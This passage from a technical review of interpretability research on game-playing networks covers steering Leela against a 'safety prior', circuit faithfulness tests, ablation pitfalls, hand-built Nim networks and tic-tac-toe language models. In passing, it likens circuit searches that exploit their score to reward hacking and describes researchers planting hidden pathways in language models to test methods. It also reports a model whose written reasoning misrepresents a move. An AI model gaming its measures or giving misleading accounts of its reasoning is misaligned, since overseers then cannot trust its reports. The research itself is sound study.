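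The quiet moves that replace the solutions suggested to Sandmann and colleagues that the last layers favour safe play. To measure this, they used the evaluation function of Stockfish 8, a chess engine from 2016 that scores features such as king safety and threats with formulas that people wrote. For each legal move $m$, they calculated how much the move changes a concept's score, $\Delta c_m = c(s \cdot m) - c(s)$. A layer's concept preference is the average change, weighted by the layer's move probabilities:

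$$\Delta c_k = \sum_m \pi_k(m)\, \Delta c_m$$

Suppose a sacrifice lowers the player's king safety by 60 points and a retreat raises it by 40. A layer that gives the sacrifice 80% probability and the retreat 20% has a preference of 0.8 × (−60) + 0.2 × 40 = −40. If the output gives them 10% and 90%, its preference is +30. This measure shows whether a layer favours moves that improve king safety, whereas a probe tests whether the layer contains information about king safety.

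In 10,000 positions from engine games, the early and middle layers favoured moves that create threats and expose the opponent's king. From about layer 11 onward, the preference shifted towards moves that protect the player's own king and reduce the opponent's threats. The researchers call this later preference a safety prior, meaning a learned preference that is right on average in the training games.

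### Steering against safe play

A shift in preferences doesn't show what causes the failures, so Sandmann and colleagues also intervened. For each concept and layer, they calculated the direction in which a small change to the activations would most increase the final policy's preference for that concept. Averaging over positions and squares gave a single vector $v$ of length one, which they added to all 64 squares:

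$$\tilde{h} = h + \alpha\, n\, v$$

Here $n$ is the average length of the activation vectors at that layer, and $\alpha$ is now the steering strength. A negative $\alpha$ reduces the concept's influence on the network.

The best setting reduced the weight on the opponent's threats after layer 13, with $\alpha = -0.5$. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, Leela solved 519 it had previously failed and failed 129 it had previously solved, which raised its score from 88.6% to 92.5%. Choosing the strength on half of the puzzles and testing on the other half gave almost the same result (92.4%). The researchers then removed 53 forgotten puzzles that were also in the general set, applied the setting to the rest, and recovered 71.7% of those.

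Random directions did much worse, but they are a weak control. The vector might work simply by promoting captures, checks and sacrifices, because the correct first move is one of these in 98.3% of forgotten puzzles. Across 31 Stockfish concepts, those that separated these moves more sharply from the alternatives tended to work better for steering, with a rank correlation of 0.45 for recovering forgotten puzzles. But three of the four safety-related concepts worked clearly better than this relationship predicts. The exception was the player's own king safety, perhaps the most obvious meaning of "safe play".

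Steering also worked early in the network. Increasing the preference for exposing the opponent's king after layer 2 raised the score to 92.1%, though Leela then failed 186 puzzles it had previously solved. In the forgotten puzzles that this steering recovered, the lens showed little change through the intermediate layers, and about three quarters of the improvement in the correct move's log odds appeared only in the last layer. This suggests that the early steering mostly weakened the final rejection of the correct move rather than helping the network find it.

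### What training would have rewarded

Leela's policy head learned to copy the results of a search. If that search also missed these sacrifices, Leela might be missing them because it copied the search accurately.

Sandmann and colleagues ruled this out by running the self-play search on every forgotten puzzle with its original settings. On average, the search put 93.1% of its visits on the correct move, and the correct move was its top choice in 99.4% of the puzzles. The policy after layer 13 was closer to this target than the final policy in 77.5% of forgotten puzzles. The search succeeds because it tries every first move at least once, and the value head usually rates the position as winning once the correct move is played.

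These positions probably never came up in training, so the most likely explanation is that Leela learned a preference that worked well in its training games and applies it to unusual positions where it fails.

### Is it really caution?

There is strong evidence that the last layer demotes correct moves, but weaker evidence that it does so because it favors safer moves.

The Stockfish concepts are stand-ins for Leela's own features, and nobody knows how closely the two match. The concepts evaluate the board one move ahead, using formulas from 2016. The shift towards safety also happens while playing strength rises by more than 1,000 Elo points. Strong players protect their kings, so some of the shift may reflect better play.

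Puzzle solutions tend to be bold moves, so almost anything that makes Leela more aggressive should improve its puzzle score. With the best steering setting, Leela also solved 34.4% of the general puzzles that no layer had previously solved. In those puzzles, steering can't have restored a solution that the lens had detected, although the lens may have missed one. A match between the steered and unsteered networks in ordinary games would show how much the extra aggression weakens Leela's play.

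No one has traced the override to particular neurons either. A good next step would be to ablate the last MLP's neurons one at a time on forgotten puzzles, then use decision trees like those for Othello-GPT to see what the responsible neurons detect. If they respond to danger around the king, that would support the safety explanation much more directly than steering does. Lin and colleagues also suggested that a newer Leela network missed a mate in one because it overvalued safety, but they didn't trace that error to particular neurons.

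The last layer also improves Leela's play by about 600 Elo points, and without it Leela would get 23.3% of the solved puzzles wrong. The comparison changes once Leela can search. The table below combines the forgotten and solved puzzles, using rates that Sandmann and colleagues report for each set. With a search budget of one, Leela plays its policy's top move.

| Positions searched | Policy from the last layer | Policy from layer 13 |
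|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 68% |
| 8 | 88% | 92% |

At least on these tactical puzzles, the last layer's policy is better without search, but layer 13's policy is better with a little search. A plausible reason is that search can quickly reject a bad sacrifice but takes longer to find a good one to which the policy assigns a low probability.

### Networks that imitate people

Knowledge can also fail to reach the output because the model is trained to make mistakes. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied Maia-2, a predecessor of Maia-3 that also takes player ratings as input. It used over a million positions in which Maia-2 blunders when given a low rating and plays the best move when given a high one. Linear probes for 172 chess concepts, such as threats to particular pieces, were about 96% accurate at every rating, so the low-rated setting doesn't remove this information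 from the network.

Jiao and colleagues then retrained only the final layer, which turns the network's last vector into move logits, to choose the best move. At the lowest ratings, accuracy on new positions rose from 14.4% to 82.8%. The new layer is linear, so most of what it needed must already have been in the vector. But they trained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers lost much of their advantage on positions involving other concepts, so the result depends partly on what the retraining taught. Steering with sparse features, without this retraining, reached 42.7%. Maia-2's training rewards its blunders, whereas Leela's training does not reward its override.

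Move predictions in a chess network trained on written games seem to settle earlier than Leela's. *Decoding Chess Mastery* (Davis and Sukthankar, 2024) applied the logit lens to a 12-layer GPT-2 model that predicts the next move in human games. The model represents each move as two tokens, the starting square and the destination. Over the first ten moves of 1,000 games, early layers already gave high scores to the squares that the final layer ranked highly. By layer 9, the scores had a median cosine similarity of 92% with the final ones. The top choice typically settled only in the last three layers, but earlier layers' top choices were usually plausible too.

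The contrast with Leela may come from the task as much as from the network. Common opening moves are easy to predict from frequency alone, and once the starting square is fixed, few destinations remain. The measures also differ. Cosine similarity covers the model's whole vocabulary of 77 tokens, so two layers can score highly just because both give low scores to the same implausible squares, whereas Sandmann and colleagues compared rankings of legal moves. A fairer comparison would test both networks on the same tactical positions with the same measure.

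## Testing whether a proposed circuit explains the play

Ablation, patching, sparse features and decision trees all lead to the same kind of proposal, that certain parts of the network, connected in a certain way, choose the move. The proposal can be wrong because the network's moves don't depend on those parts, or because the parts do choose the move but follow a different strategy from the one the researcher named. Researchers have worked on the first problem mostly in language models. Games also allow a good test of the second, because the best move is often known.

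### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let $F$ measure how strongly a network shows some behaviour, such as the average lead of the best move's logit over the strongest alternative. $F(M)$ is the result for the full network, and $F(C)$ is the result when the researcher replaces the output of everything outside the circuit $C$. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, proposed three criteria:

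- **Faithfulness:** $|F(M) - F(C)|$ is small.
- **Completeness:** $|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$ is small for every set of parts $K$ in the circuit.
- **Minimality:** for every part $v$ in the circuit, there is some set $K$ of other parts for which $|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$ is large.

Completeness matters when two groups of components in a network do the same job. Suppose groups A and B each detect an opponent's threat, and either is enough to trigger a block. A circuit that contains only A is faithful but incomplete. If the researcher removes A from both the circuit and the full network, the circuit stops blocking while the network still blocks using B. If the circuit contains both groups, removing one part of A makes no difference while B works. Removing that part does make a difference once B has been removed, so it still passes the minimality test.

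Wang and colleagues applied the criteria to a circuit of 26 attention heads that GPT-2 small uses to complete a sentence with the right name. The full model's $F$ was 3.56 logits and the circuit's was within 0.46 of that, a faithfulness of 87%. Randomly chosen sets $K$ gave small completeness gaps, but a search for the worst case found a gap of 3.09. Checking every set would take about 67 million runs ($2^{26}$) per sentence. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) shrinks circuits partly to make such exhaustive checks possible. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) explains that minimality also comes in several strengths. It is much easier to show that no single part can be removed than to show that no group of parts can.

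Later papers usually rescale faithfulness:

$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{F(C) - F(\varnothing)}{F(M) - F(\varnothing)}$$

where $F(\varnothing)$ is the result with every part replaced. A score of 1 means that the circuit recovers the full behaviour. Scores above 1 are possible and aren't a bonus. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) attributes them to circuits that leave out parts which, on balance, suppress the answer. The word "completeness" has also acquired a second meaning. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026), it refers to how much behaviour is left after removing the circuit, so a perfect circuit scores 0. That is the necessity test below.

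### Four tests in order

| Test | What the researcher does | Pass | Fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Necessity | Removes the circuit | The move's score collapses, and removing similar random parts does little | Little changes, or random parts do as much damage |
| Sufficiency | Keeps only the circuit | The network plays the same moves, mistakes included | The moves change, or a random set does as well |
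| Specificity | Removes the circuit in control positions | Play there barely changes | Play gets worse everywhere |
| Transfer | Repeats the tests on new positions | The scores are similar | The scores fall towards those of random parts |

**Necessity.** Removing any large set of parts does some harm, so the comparison with random parts is essential. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, build it into their measure:

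$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy without random parts} - \text{accuracy without the circuit}}{\text{accuracy of the full model}}$$

The random set has the same number of parts of each type as the circuit. Suppose a network scores 90% intact, 80% without the random set and 30% without the circuit. The circuit's necessity is then (80 − 30)/90, or about 0.56.

The result of a sufficiency test applies only to the places where the researcher replaced something. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes a test that keeps 67 heads and replaces the others only at the last token. Everything before that token runs normally, so the test checks how the model reads out the answer but not how it prepared the information. Similarly, if a researcher replaced parts of Leela only on g6, the other squares could still compute the checkmate on h4.

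**Specificity.** Li and Subramani found circuits for six tasks in five language models. When the circuits consisted of whole heads and MLP layers, removing a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's. Most of these circuits had passed the necessity test, but largely because they contained components needed for every task. For circuits made of individual neurons, the difference was 29.4 points. But the important neurons varied so much between examples that the shared circuit contained only about 4% of those found for a typical example.

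In games, a good control position involves a similar move made for a different reason. For example, tests on knight moves that forked nothing showed that Maia-3's supposed fork detector was not a fork detector. The Othello experiments used a second pattern that made the same square legal.

**Transfer.** Testing whether a circuit transfers to other inputs matters most when an automated search found it, because a search that maximises faithfulness can exploit quirks of the score. *MechRL* (2026) compares this risk to reward hacking. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), one circuit scored 0.07 on the two-person sentences used to find it and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on another variant of the task scored 0.42 on the two-person sentences, so the search had not found the best circuit even for its own data.

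The new positions should vary whatever the proposed rule treats as irrelevant. A blocking rule in tic-tac-toe applies to all eight lines, but a network may have learned each line separately. If a circuit found on rows fails on columns, the researcher can still claim that it blocks rows. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (2026) also recommends repeating the whole search from different random starts, a check that its own example circuit failed.

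### How much the ablation method matters

A circuit's score depends partly on what the researcher puts in place of the removed parts. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, retested the name circuit with other reasonable choices, such as replacing connections instead of whole heads, or using values from another sentence instead of averages. The original score was 87%, but some combinations gave more than 100% and others less than 0%. Scores also varied widely between sentences, so a good average can hide many cases where the circuit fails.

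Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness at least identifies the better of two equally large circuits. They ran each circuit on new prompts, replacing the signals outside it with values from other prompts. The better circuit was the one that gave the full model's answer more often or, in a task about comparing years, completed the sentence with a valid year more often. In the year task, the worse circuit scored as more faithful in 4.4% of pairs when they measured faithfulness with the same kind of replacement, and in 53.4% when they used zeros. In the pairs where the worse circuit scored as more faithful with zeros, it gave a valid year 25.5 percentage points less often than the other circuit on average.

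This comparison favours values from other prompts, because the definition of "better" uses them too. Zeros were also not always the worst choice. When Geng and colleagues compared the published name circuit with altered versions of it, using averages led them to pick the worse circuit in 33.9% of pairs, while using zeros did so in only 3.9%.

Other results hardly depend on the replacement method. Li and Subramani found a correlation of 0.97 between the accuracy drops caused by replacing values with zeros and with averages. In *Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025), removing the heads that make a model add one to every sum returned it to ordinary addition under all three replacement methods tried. Both studies removed only a small part of the network, whereas a sufficiency test replaces almost everything, so necessity results may be more reliable than sufficiency results. For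 a game network, it is sensible to run each test with both averages and values from other legal positions, and to distrust any conclusion that holds for only one of them.

These scores also measure only the final output, as *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) points out. Causal scrubbing is a stricter test of what the parts compute. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes it as replacing activations with those from inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. If certain neurons register only whether the opponent threatens square 6, replacing their activations with those from any other board where the threat is likewise present or absent should not change the move. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that its circuits are not fully faithful by this standard, even though they come from networks trained to have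 unusually few connections.

### Positions where the heuristic and the best move differ

A circuit can pass all of these tests and still be a rule of thumb, because faithfulness measures agreement with the network and not with good play. To tell the two apart, the researcher needs positions where they recommend different moves. If $H(s)$ is the set of moves that the heuristic recommends in position $s$, and $A^*(s)$ is the set of best moves, these positions are

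$$D = \{s : H(s) \neq \varnothing \text{ and } H(s) \cap A^*(s) = \varnothing\}$$

Positions where a simple list of rules fails to give optimal play can be rare. *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games* (Garrido Merchán, 2026) describes a ranked list of tic-tac-toe rules: win, block, make a fork, block a fork, then take the centre, a corner or a side. The list needs correcting in only 80 of the 4,520 unfinished positions. A random sample of 200 positions would contain three or four of these, so a network that followed the list would look almost optimal. In a small version of Dots and Boxes, a similar list needs 556 corrections in 4,095 positions, because completing a box is not always the best move.

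The researcher should use the rules of the game to choose the positions, before looking at the network's moves. If the researcher chooses positions because the network got them wrong, almost any change to the network will seem to help. The chess puzzles that Leela solves and then gets wrong have this problem, because a puzzle is only included if the full network fails it.

#### A worked example in tic-tac-toe

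Suppose the suspected heuristic is "block a threat", which means taking the square where the opponent could complete a line next turn. X is to move on all three boards.

```
Conflict      Agreement     No threat
X X 3         X X O         X X 3
O O 6         O O 6         O 5 6
X O 9         X 8 9         X O O
```

The conflict board is the position used to introduce minimax. O threatens to win on 6, but X can win at once on 3. Blocking on 6 only draws (a value loss of 1), and taking 9 loses (a value loss of 2). The agreement board differs by one disc, which closes X's line. Blocking on 6 still draws, but it is now the best move because the others lose. On the third board, X can still win on 3, but there is nothing to block.

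Some boards that offer both a win and a block don't belong in the conflict group. If the blocking disc also gives X a second threat, X may still win a move later, and blocking is then as good as winning immediately unless the labels score faster wins higher.

Suppose a probe can read "O threatens 6" from a group of neurons, and the researcher removes the group. The network results below are invented. Each is an expected value loss, which is the average of the moves' value losses weighted by their probabilities. For example, if the network gives 10% to 3, 85% to 6 and 5% to 9, the expected value loss is 0.10 × 0 + 0.85 × 1 + 0.05 × 2 = 0.95.

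| What the neurons do | Conflict board, before → after removal | Agreement board, before → after removal | Top move on the conflict board with only these neurons kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply a blocking rule that decides the move | 0.95 → 0.60 | 0.10 → 0.60 | 6 |
| Apply a blocking rule that a separate winning rule overrides | 0.06 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.60 | 6 |
| Compute the value of each move | 0.06 → 0.85 | 0.05 → 0.60 | 3 |
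| Hold a fact that the network doesn't use | 0.06 → 0.06 | 0.05 → 0.05 | no preference |

The clearest sign of a heuristic is that removing it improves play on the conflict board and worsens play on the agreement board. In a network trained to imitate weak players, such a heuristic may accurately copy how they play.

The overridden blocking rule is easier to misread. The network plays the best move on both boards, but it does so using two rules of thumb. A researcher who tested only the conflict board would conclude that the neurons are unused, and one who tested only the agreement board might think they are part of an optimal strategy. When the researcher keeps only these neurons, the network prefers move 6, which reveals the blocking rule.

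If removing the neurons damages play on both boards, that fits an optimal rule, but the neurons could also be doing something more basic, such as tracking which squares are empty. Keeping only those neurons helps to distinguish the two, because neurons that only track empty squares would not produce a preference for square 3. The no-threat board helps to confirm a blocking rule, because removing the neurons that implement one should not affect play there.

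Even if a proposed circuit passes every test, the model may still be using a longer list of heuristics. The next step is to write down that list, find the positions where it fails, such as the 80 above, and repeat the experiment on those positions.

### How the tests mislead

#### Other parts take over

A circuit in constant use can look unused if other parts of the model compensate when it is removed. In GPT-2 small, for example, backup heads compensate for the loss of the three main heads that copy the right name. Wang and colleagues, who discovered these backups, suspected that they came from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches parts of the model off. But McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found the same kind of compensation in models trained without dropout. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) reports this compensation across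 model sizes and families.

Compensation can reverse the ranking of heads by measured effect. In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) measured an effect of 0.74 for removing the backup heads and 0.14 for removing the main ones. When they held later parts of the model at their original values, so that those parts could not react to the removal, the effect was 0.60 for the backup heads and 1.16 for the main ones.

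Gong and colleagues look for backup heads by measuring the effect of removing each remaining head twice, once in the full network and once after removing the main heads. They rank the heads by how much the effect grows. This ranking scored 0.94 at identifying the known backups, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Removing heads one at a time from the full network scored 0.60. Removing other groups of three heads did not reveal the backups, although it did similar damage. Researchers should run the same check on a game network before concluding that it doesn't use a representation.

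#### Unnatural activations

Interventions often produce activations that no real input would, as Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) showed in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*. These activations can switch on a pathway that is normally inactive, so that the output changes as predicted but for a reason unrelated to normal play.

In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted such pathways in four language models and checked that the pathways stayed inactive on all the test prompts. They then used a method that trains a direction for swapping information between inputs. On a pronoun task, when the planted pathways were of a kind visible in single neurons, 81–100% of the method's successes relied mainly on them. Measuring how unusual the altered activations were at the point of intervention did not detect these false successes.

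A better check reruns the intervention while keeping every later neuron within the range it has on ordinary inputs with the same output. If the effect disappears, it probably came from an unnatural pathway. The check worked well except when every neuron in the pathway stayed within its normal range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen found almost no neuron-level signs of unnatural pathways in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, but in Qwen2.5-7B, about 30% of one method's successes on a grammar task were suspect. In a chess network, the normal ranges could come from legal positions in which the network chooses the same move. The check is especially important for strong steering, such as reversing the bishop features in Leela.

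#### Readable but unused facts

Probes can read facts that the network doesn't use, as in the one-layer Othello networks. But if changing the network's representation of a fact leaves the move unchanged, the researcher still has to rule out backups and other copies of the same information before calling the fact unused.

#### The best move for the wrong reason

A network can closely match optimal play simply because the test positions are too easy. Garrido Merchán describes a network for the chess ending of king and queen against king that delivers checkmate in all 2,448 positions where it can do so in one move, so it would score perfectly on a benchmark of those positions. Yet it won only 9.13% of full games against an opponent that always chose the reply worst for the network. It had an exact test for checkmate but no plan for reaching it.

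### Networks whose mechanism is known

Researchers can check a test's result against the true circuit if someone set the network's weights by hand, but not if the network learned them in training. Garrido Merchán had a language model write the weights of ten game-playing networks without training them. One of the networks plays Nim with three piles of up to seven objects.

The exclusive-or of two binary digits $a$ and $b$ needs only two neurons, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero:

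$$a \oplus b = \text{ReLU}(a+b) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(a+b-1)$$

The network uses this identity in four steps:

1. It computes the exclusive-or of the three piles, $X$, digit by digit.
2. It computes a target size for each pile, $p_i \oplus X$, where $p_i$ is the pile's current size.
3. For each of 24 possible actions (three piles, eight final sizes), it checks whether the action brings the pile to its target.
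4. It scores these balancing moves above other legal moves, and illegal moves far below both.

With piles of 3, 4 and 5, $X$ is 2 and the targets are 1, 6 and 7, so the network reduces the pile of 3 to 1. Garrido Merchán checked the 4,323-parameter network against every possible sequence of replies, and it never lost from any of the 448 winning positions.

Because the mechanism is known, a researcher can predict what each tool should find:

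- **Patching:** copying $X = 1$ from a position with piles of 1, 2 and 2 changes the targets to 2, 5 and 4. The network should now reduce the 3 to 2 or the 5 to 4, both of which lose.
- **Zero ablation:** with $X$ set to 0, every target equals the pile's current size. No move counts as balancing, so the network should play a legal move without regard to winning.
- **Single neurons:** neither neuron in the identity equals the exclusive-or by itself. A search for one "exclusive-or neuron" should fail, while a linear probe that reads both should succeed.
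- **Probing:** a linear probe can read the total number of objects from the input, although the total plays no part in the choice of move. A method that treats everything a probe can read as part of the strategy would be wrong here.

The other two hand-built networks also have known mechanisms, but they differ from the Nim network's. In Wythoff's game, a relative of Nim in which a player may also take equal numbers from both piles, the network relies on 57 stored answers for 64 positions. The tic-tac-toe network combines the ranked rules with 80 stored exceptions. All three networks play perfectly, so they make a good test of whether a method can distinguish a general algorithm, a lookup table and a set of heuristics. A researcher could also add a second copy of the Nim calculation that becomes active only when the first fails, to see which methods detect a backup.

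These networks have no attention heads, and their weights are far tidier than trained weights, so a tool that works on them may still fail on Leela, though a tool that fails on them is suspect. The models in InterpBench are closer to real transformers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) explains that each one starts as a short program, which a compiler called Tracr turns into a transformer. The transformer is then retrained so that its weights look more natural while the circuit stays the same. Geng and colleagues included ten of these models in their tests. In one of them, faithfulness measured with zeros scored the worse circuit higher in 71.7% of comparisons between the known circuit and an altered version.

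Even when a mechanism is fully known, which parts belong to the circuit can depend on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model in which one connection carries only the positions of the tokens. Because this information is the same for every input, replacing it with the value from another input changes nothing, while replacing it with zeros breaks the model. The connection therefore counts as part of the circuit only under zero ablation. The same problem arises with square identities in a chess network, since a square such as h4 keeps its identity in every board position. An answer key for a game network therefore has to specify the ablation method as well as the parts.

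## Comparing learned strategies with perfect play in tic-tac-toe and Nim

Garrido Merchán's hand-built networks play tic-tac-toe and Nim without a mistake, so a small network can implement a perfect strategy for either game. Networks that learn these games usually play them imperfectly. Since every position has a known best move, researchers can see exactly where a learned strategy goes wrong, and the pattern of mistakes is often a good clue to what the network learned instead.

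### Language models trained on tic-tac-toe

Nagar and Tan started with three small language models: Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion. The prompt describes a position in words, and the model writes out some reasoning and then gives a number for its move. It earns equal rewards for making a legal move, using the required format and choosing the best move according to minimax. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever leads to these rewards. Unlike Leela, these models can spread a calculation over many words before answering.

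Rotating or mirroring a tic-tac-toe board doesn't change the strategy, so the 5,478 positions fall into 765 symmetry groups of up to eight boards. This complicates testing because a random split can put versions of the same board in both the training and test sets. If 80% of the positions go into the training set, the chance that a test board from a group of eight has no rotated or mirrored version there is 0.2⁷, or about 1 in 78,000. In Nagar and Tan's random split, all 549 test positions had such a version in the training set, so they trained separate models on a second split that keeps each symmetry group together. The table shows how often the larger Qwen model chose a best move.

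| Split | Training positions | Held-out positions |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 78.7% | 77.1% |
| Whole symmetry groups | 72.9% | 71.9% |

The model did almost as well on new boards as on familiar ones, even when it had never seen a rotated or mirrored version of the new board, so it can't simply have memorised the answers.

Before this training, the model chose a best move only 8.0% of the time, even when the researchers forced it to use the required format. It did better when it learned to make legal moves before learning the best ones (75.6%, compared with 71.6% for learning the best moves directly). Learning legal moves first made a much larger difference for Llama (27.3%, compared with 10.4%).

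The larger Qwen model clearly outperforms a random player on boards with many legal moves (63.6% against 39.2%), but it is far from perfect. It lost 84 of 154 full games, mostly played against larger commercial models, whereas a perfect player never loses at tic-tac-toe. About 77% of its moves in completed games were optimal. If mistakes were independent, a player with that rate would make four moves without a mistake only about 35% of the time.

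Some of the mistakes are elementary. Here the model plays O:

```
O 2 3
X X O
7 X 9
```

X threatens to complete the middle column, so O has to block on 2. The model wrote that the board was full and then played 7.

The written reasoning can also make a move look better than it is. Nagar and Tan give the following position as an example of explicit planning, again with O to move:

```
O O X
X X 6
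7 O X
```

The model wrote that taking square 6 would force a win because X would then have to reply in the centre, but X already holds the centre. The move counts as optimal only because X threatens to win on both 6 and 7, so O loses equally fast whatever it plays.

### Drawn boards and rotated boards

Accuracy fell from 73% to 44% when the prompt drew the board with text characters instead of describing it in words. Replacing X and O with random symbols lowered accuracy much less. Nagar and Tan conclude that the model relies on the wording of the prompt and has no general understanding of the board.

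The drop may come more from misreading the board than from poor strategy. The version of the model trained only to make legal moves fell from 100% to 65.6% on boards shown as drawings, so it often failed to work out which squares were empty. Misreading the board leads to bad moves under any strategy. Asking the model to describe the drawing in words before it chooses a move would help separate the two problems.

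A related test still describes the game in words but changes the story. *Towards Improving Sequential Decision-Making in LLM Agents via Experience Memory* (2026) disguises Nim in several ways. In one version, the piles become light bulbs, and players dim them instead of removing objects. Every position and move has an exact counterpart in ordinary Nim, so a model that has learned the winning rule in a general form should play both versions equally well.

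Nagar and Tan also checked whether the model plays corresponding moves on rotated and mirrored boards. It did so for 56.7% of pairs from symmetry groups in the training set and 57.7% of pairs from new groups. Among pairs where each board has only one best move, the figures were 60.0% and 62.7%. A player that treats symmetric boards alike would score 100%.

The model therefore doesn't treat different orientations of a board alike, but this is weak evidence of how it chooses moves. An exact minimax player would score 100% on boards with one best move without representing symmetry. A low score can come from any method that works better in some orientations than others, such as a blocking rule learned for rows but not columns.

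The measured agreement of 60.5% is also higher than it would be if the model's success on each board were independent. In the random split, the model finds the best move in about 62% of positions that have only one. With independent successes, it would get both boards in a pair right about 39% of the time, and agreement would reach only 53% even if its mistakes corresponded every time it got both boards wrong. This is weak evidence of a shared rule, because some positions may be easy in every orientation.

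### Which facts stand out in the activations

To see what changed inside the model, Nagar and Tan passed its activations at the last token of the prompt through sparse autoencoders. They then placed all the boards on a two-dimensional map using t-SNE, which tries to put boards with similar activations near each other. Finally, they measured how well different labels separated the boards along the map's main axis.

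Their measure, the F-statistic, compares the variation between groups with the variation within them. In the table, the last two columns convert it into the share of variation along the axis that each label accounts for. With $g$ groups and $n$ boards, that share is

$$\frac{(g-1)F}{(g-1)F + (n-g)}$$

The conversion assumes five strategic categories and all 765 symmetry groups.

| Label (layer 12) | F before training | F after training | Share before | Share after |
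|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose turn it is | 5,285 | 316 | 49% | 5% |
| Early, middle or late game | 274 | 2,330 | 9% | 46% |
| Strategic situation | 82 | 194 | 6% | 12% |
| Symmetry group | 26 | 12 | 81% | 66% |

Nagar and Tan conclude that training makes the model rely more on facts explicit in the prompt, such as how many moves the players have made, while forks and symmetry remain weak. The first three rows fit this conclusion. However, the strategic label doesn't isolate forks, because a position is labeled "guaranteed win" whether the player can win immediately or has to create a fork first.

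The last row shows why F-values for different labels are hard to compare. Symmetry has the lowest F after training but accounts for the largest share of the variation. That share is also misleading because boards in the same symmetry group have the same number of pieces, so the label also captures the stage of the game. Even 765 random groups would account for about 14% of the variation. Neither number shows whether the model represents symmetry. A more direct test measured whether related boards have more similar activations than unrelated boards from the same stage. The score was 0.70 both before and after training, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

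t-SNE can distort distances, which is another reason to doubt the map. Nagar and Tan repeated the measurement on the raw activations, using the single direction in which they vary most. The share explained by whose turn it is fell from 15.1% to 6.2%, while the share explained by the stage of the game stayed at about 20%. By this measure, the stage of the game became more prominent only relative to the turn. The change on the map was also much clearer in the larger Qwen model than in the other two.

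The autoencoders learned their features from general web text. Nagar and Tan chose this because an autoencoder trained on tic-tac-toe boards might learn patterns in the boards rather than in the model. But web text contains few tic-tac-toe forks, so the autoencoders may have no feature for forks even if the model represents them.

Probes on the raw activations are the strongest part of the analysis because they don't rely on the map or the autoencoders. Linear probes identified the turn and the stage of the game perfectly even before training. For the strategic situation, they scored 0.686 before training and 0.684 after it, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. Nonlinear probes scored slightly higher (0.75 before and 0.73 after) but also showed no improvement from training.

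The model's accuracy rose from 8% to over 70% while the strategic information in these activations stayed the same. One explanation is that training taught the model to use this information better. Another is that the model works out its strategy later, as it writes its reasoning. The probes read the activations before that writing begins, so they would miss a fork the model finds along the way. Nagar and Tan acknowledge this limit. The obvious next experiment would be to repeat the probes at each step of the written reasoning.

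### What the interventions add

Nagar and Tan also tested which activations affect the model's move. They made 100 pairs of boards that differ only in the position of one opposing piece. Each board has a single best move, and the two boards in a pair have different best moves. They ran the model on one board and replaced its vector at the answer token with the vector from the other board.

Without patching, the model played the other board's best move in 10 of the 100 cases. Patching at layer 25 of 28 raised this to 66. Patching at layers 13, 17 or 21 made no difference. The information that determines the move therefore reaches the answer token between layers 21 and 25.

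This shows where the model makes the decision, but not how. The experiment replaces the whole vector, which could contain a finished answer, a description of the board or something in between. In a control where the vector came from an unrelated board, that board's move carried over in only 12 of 100 cases. A finished answer should have carried over more often, so that explanation is less likely. Perhaps the last few layers still check the move against the original prompt, in which case patching individual features at layer 25 would be more informative than patching the whole vector.

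The other intervention was steering. The model gives X's moves as numbers 1 to 9 and O's as 10 to 18. If it used the "whose turn" direction to choose between these ranges, pushing the activations along that direction should make it answer for the wrong player. This never happened at any of six layers, at any strength.

These results weaken part of the paper's conclusion. Nagar and Tan attribute the improvement to heavier use of facts in the prompt, but steering the only such fact they tested had no effect on the choice of player. They didn't steer the stage of the game, which is the fact that became more prominent on the map. They showed that training rearranges the activations in the middle of the network, but nobody has shown that the better moves depend on this rearrangement.

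### Why a partial view of Nim is worthless

A tic-tac-toe player can do fairly well with a collection of partial rules, but partial rules work much less well in Nim. Suppose a player sees piles of 3 and 4, while a third pile is hidden and equally likely to be any size from 0 to 7. The position is lost only if the exclusive-or of all three piles is zero, which requires a hidden pile of 7. If the visible piles were 2 and 6, the hidden pile would have to be 4. Whatever the visible piles are, exactly one of the eight hidden sizes makes the position lost, so seeing two of the three piles gives the player no information about who is winning.

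*Impartial Games* (Zhou and Riis, 2022) contrasts Nim with chess and Go, where seeing most of the board usually gives a fair idea of who is ahead. Neural networks tend to learn by picking up such partial clues and improving on them. Nim is difficult for them because it depends on parity, whether a list of binary digits contains an odd or even number of 1s. The exclusive-or of the heap sizes computes the parity of each binary column, and changing any single digit reverses the answer for its column.

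Zhou and Riis used AlphaZero-style self-play to train networks on Nim boards with piles of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 and so on. The networks were LSTMs, an older type that reads its input step by step, rather than transformers. With five piles, the policy's top choice was a winning move much more often than a random player's. With seven piles, it was almost no better than random.

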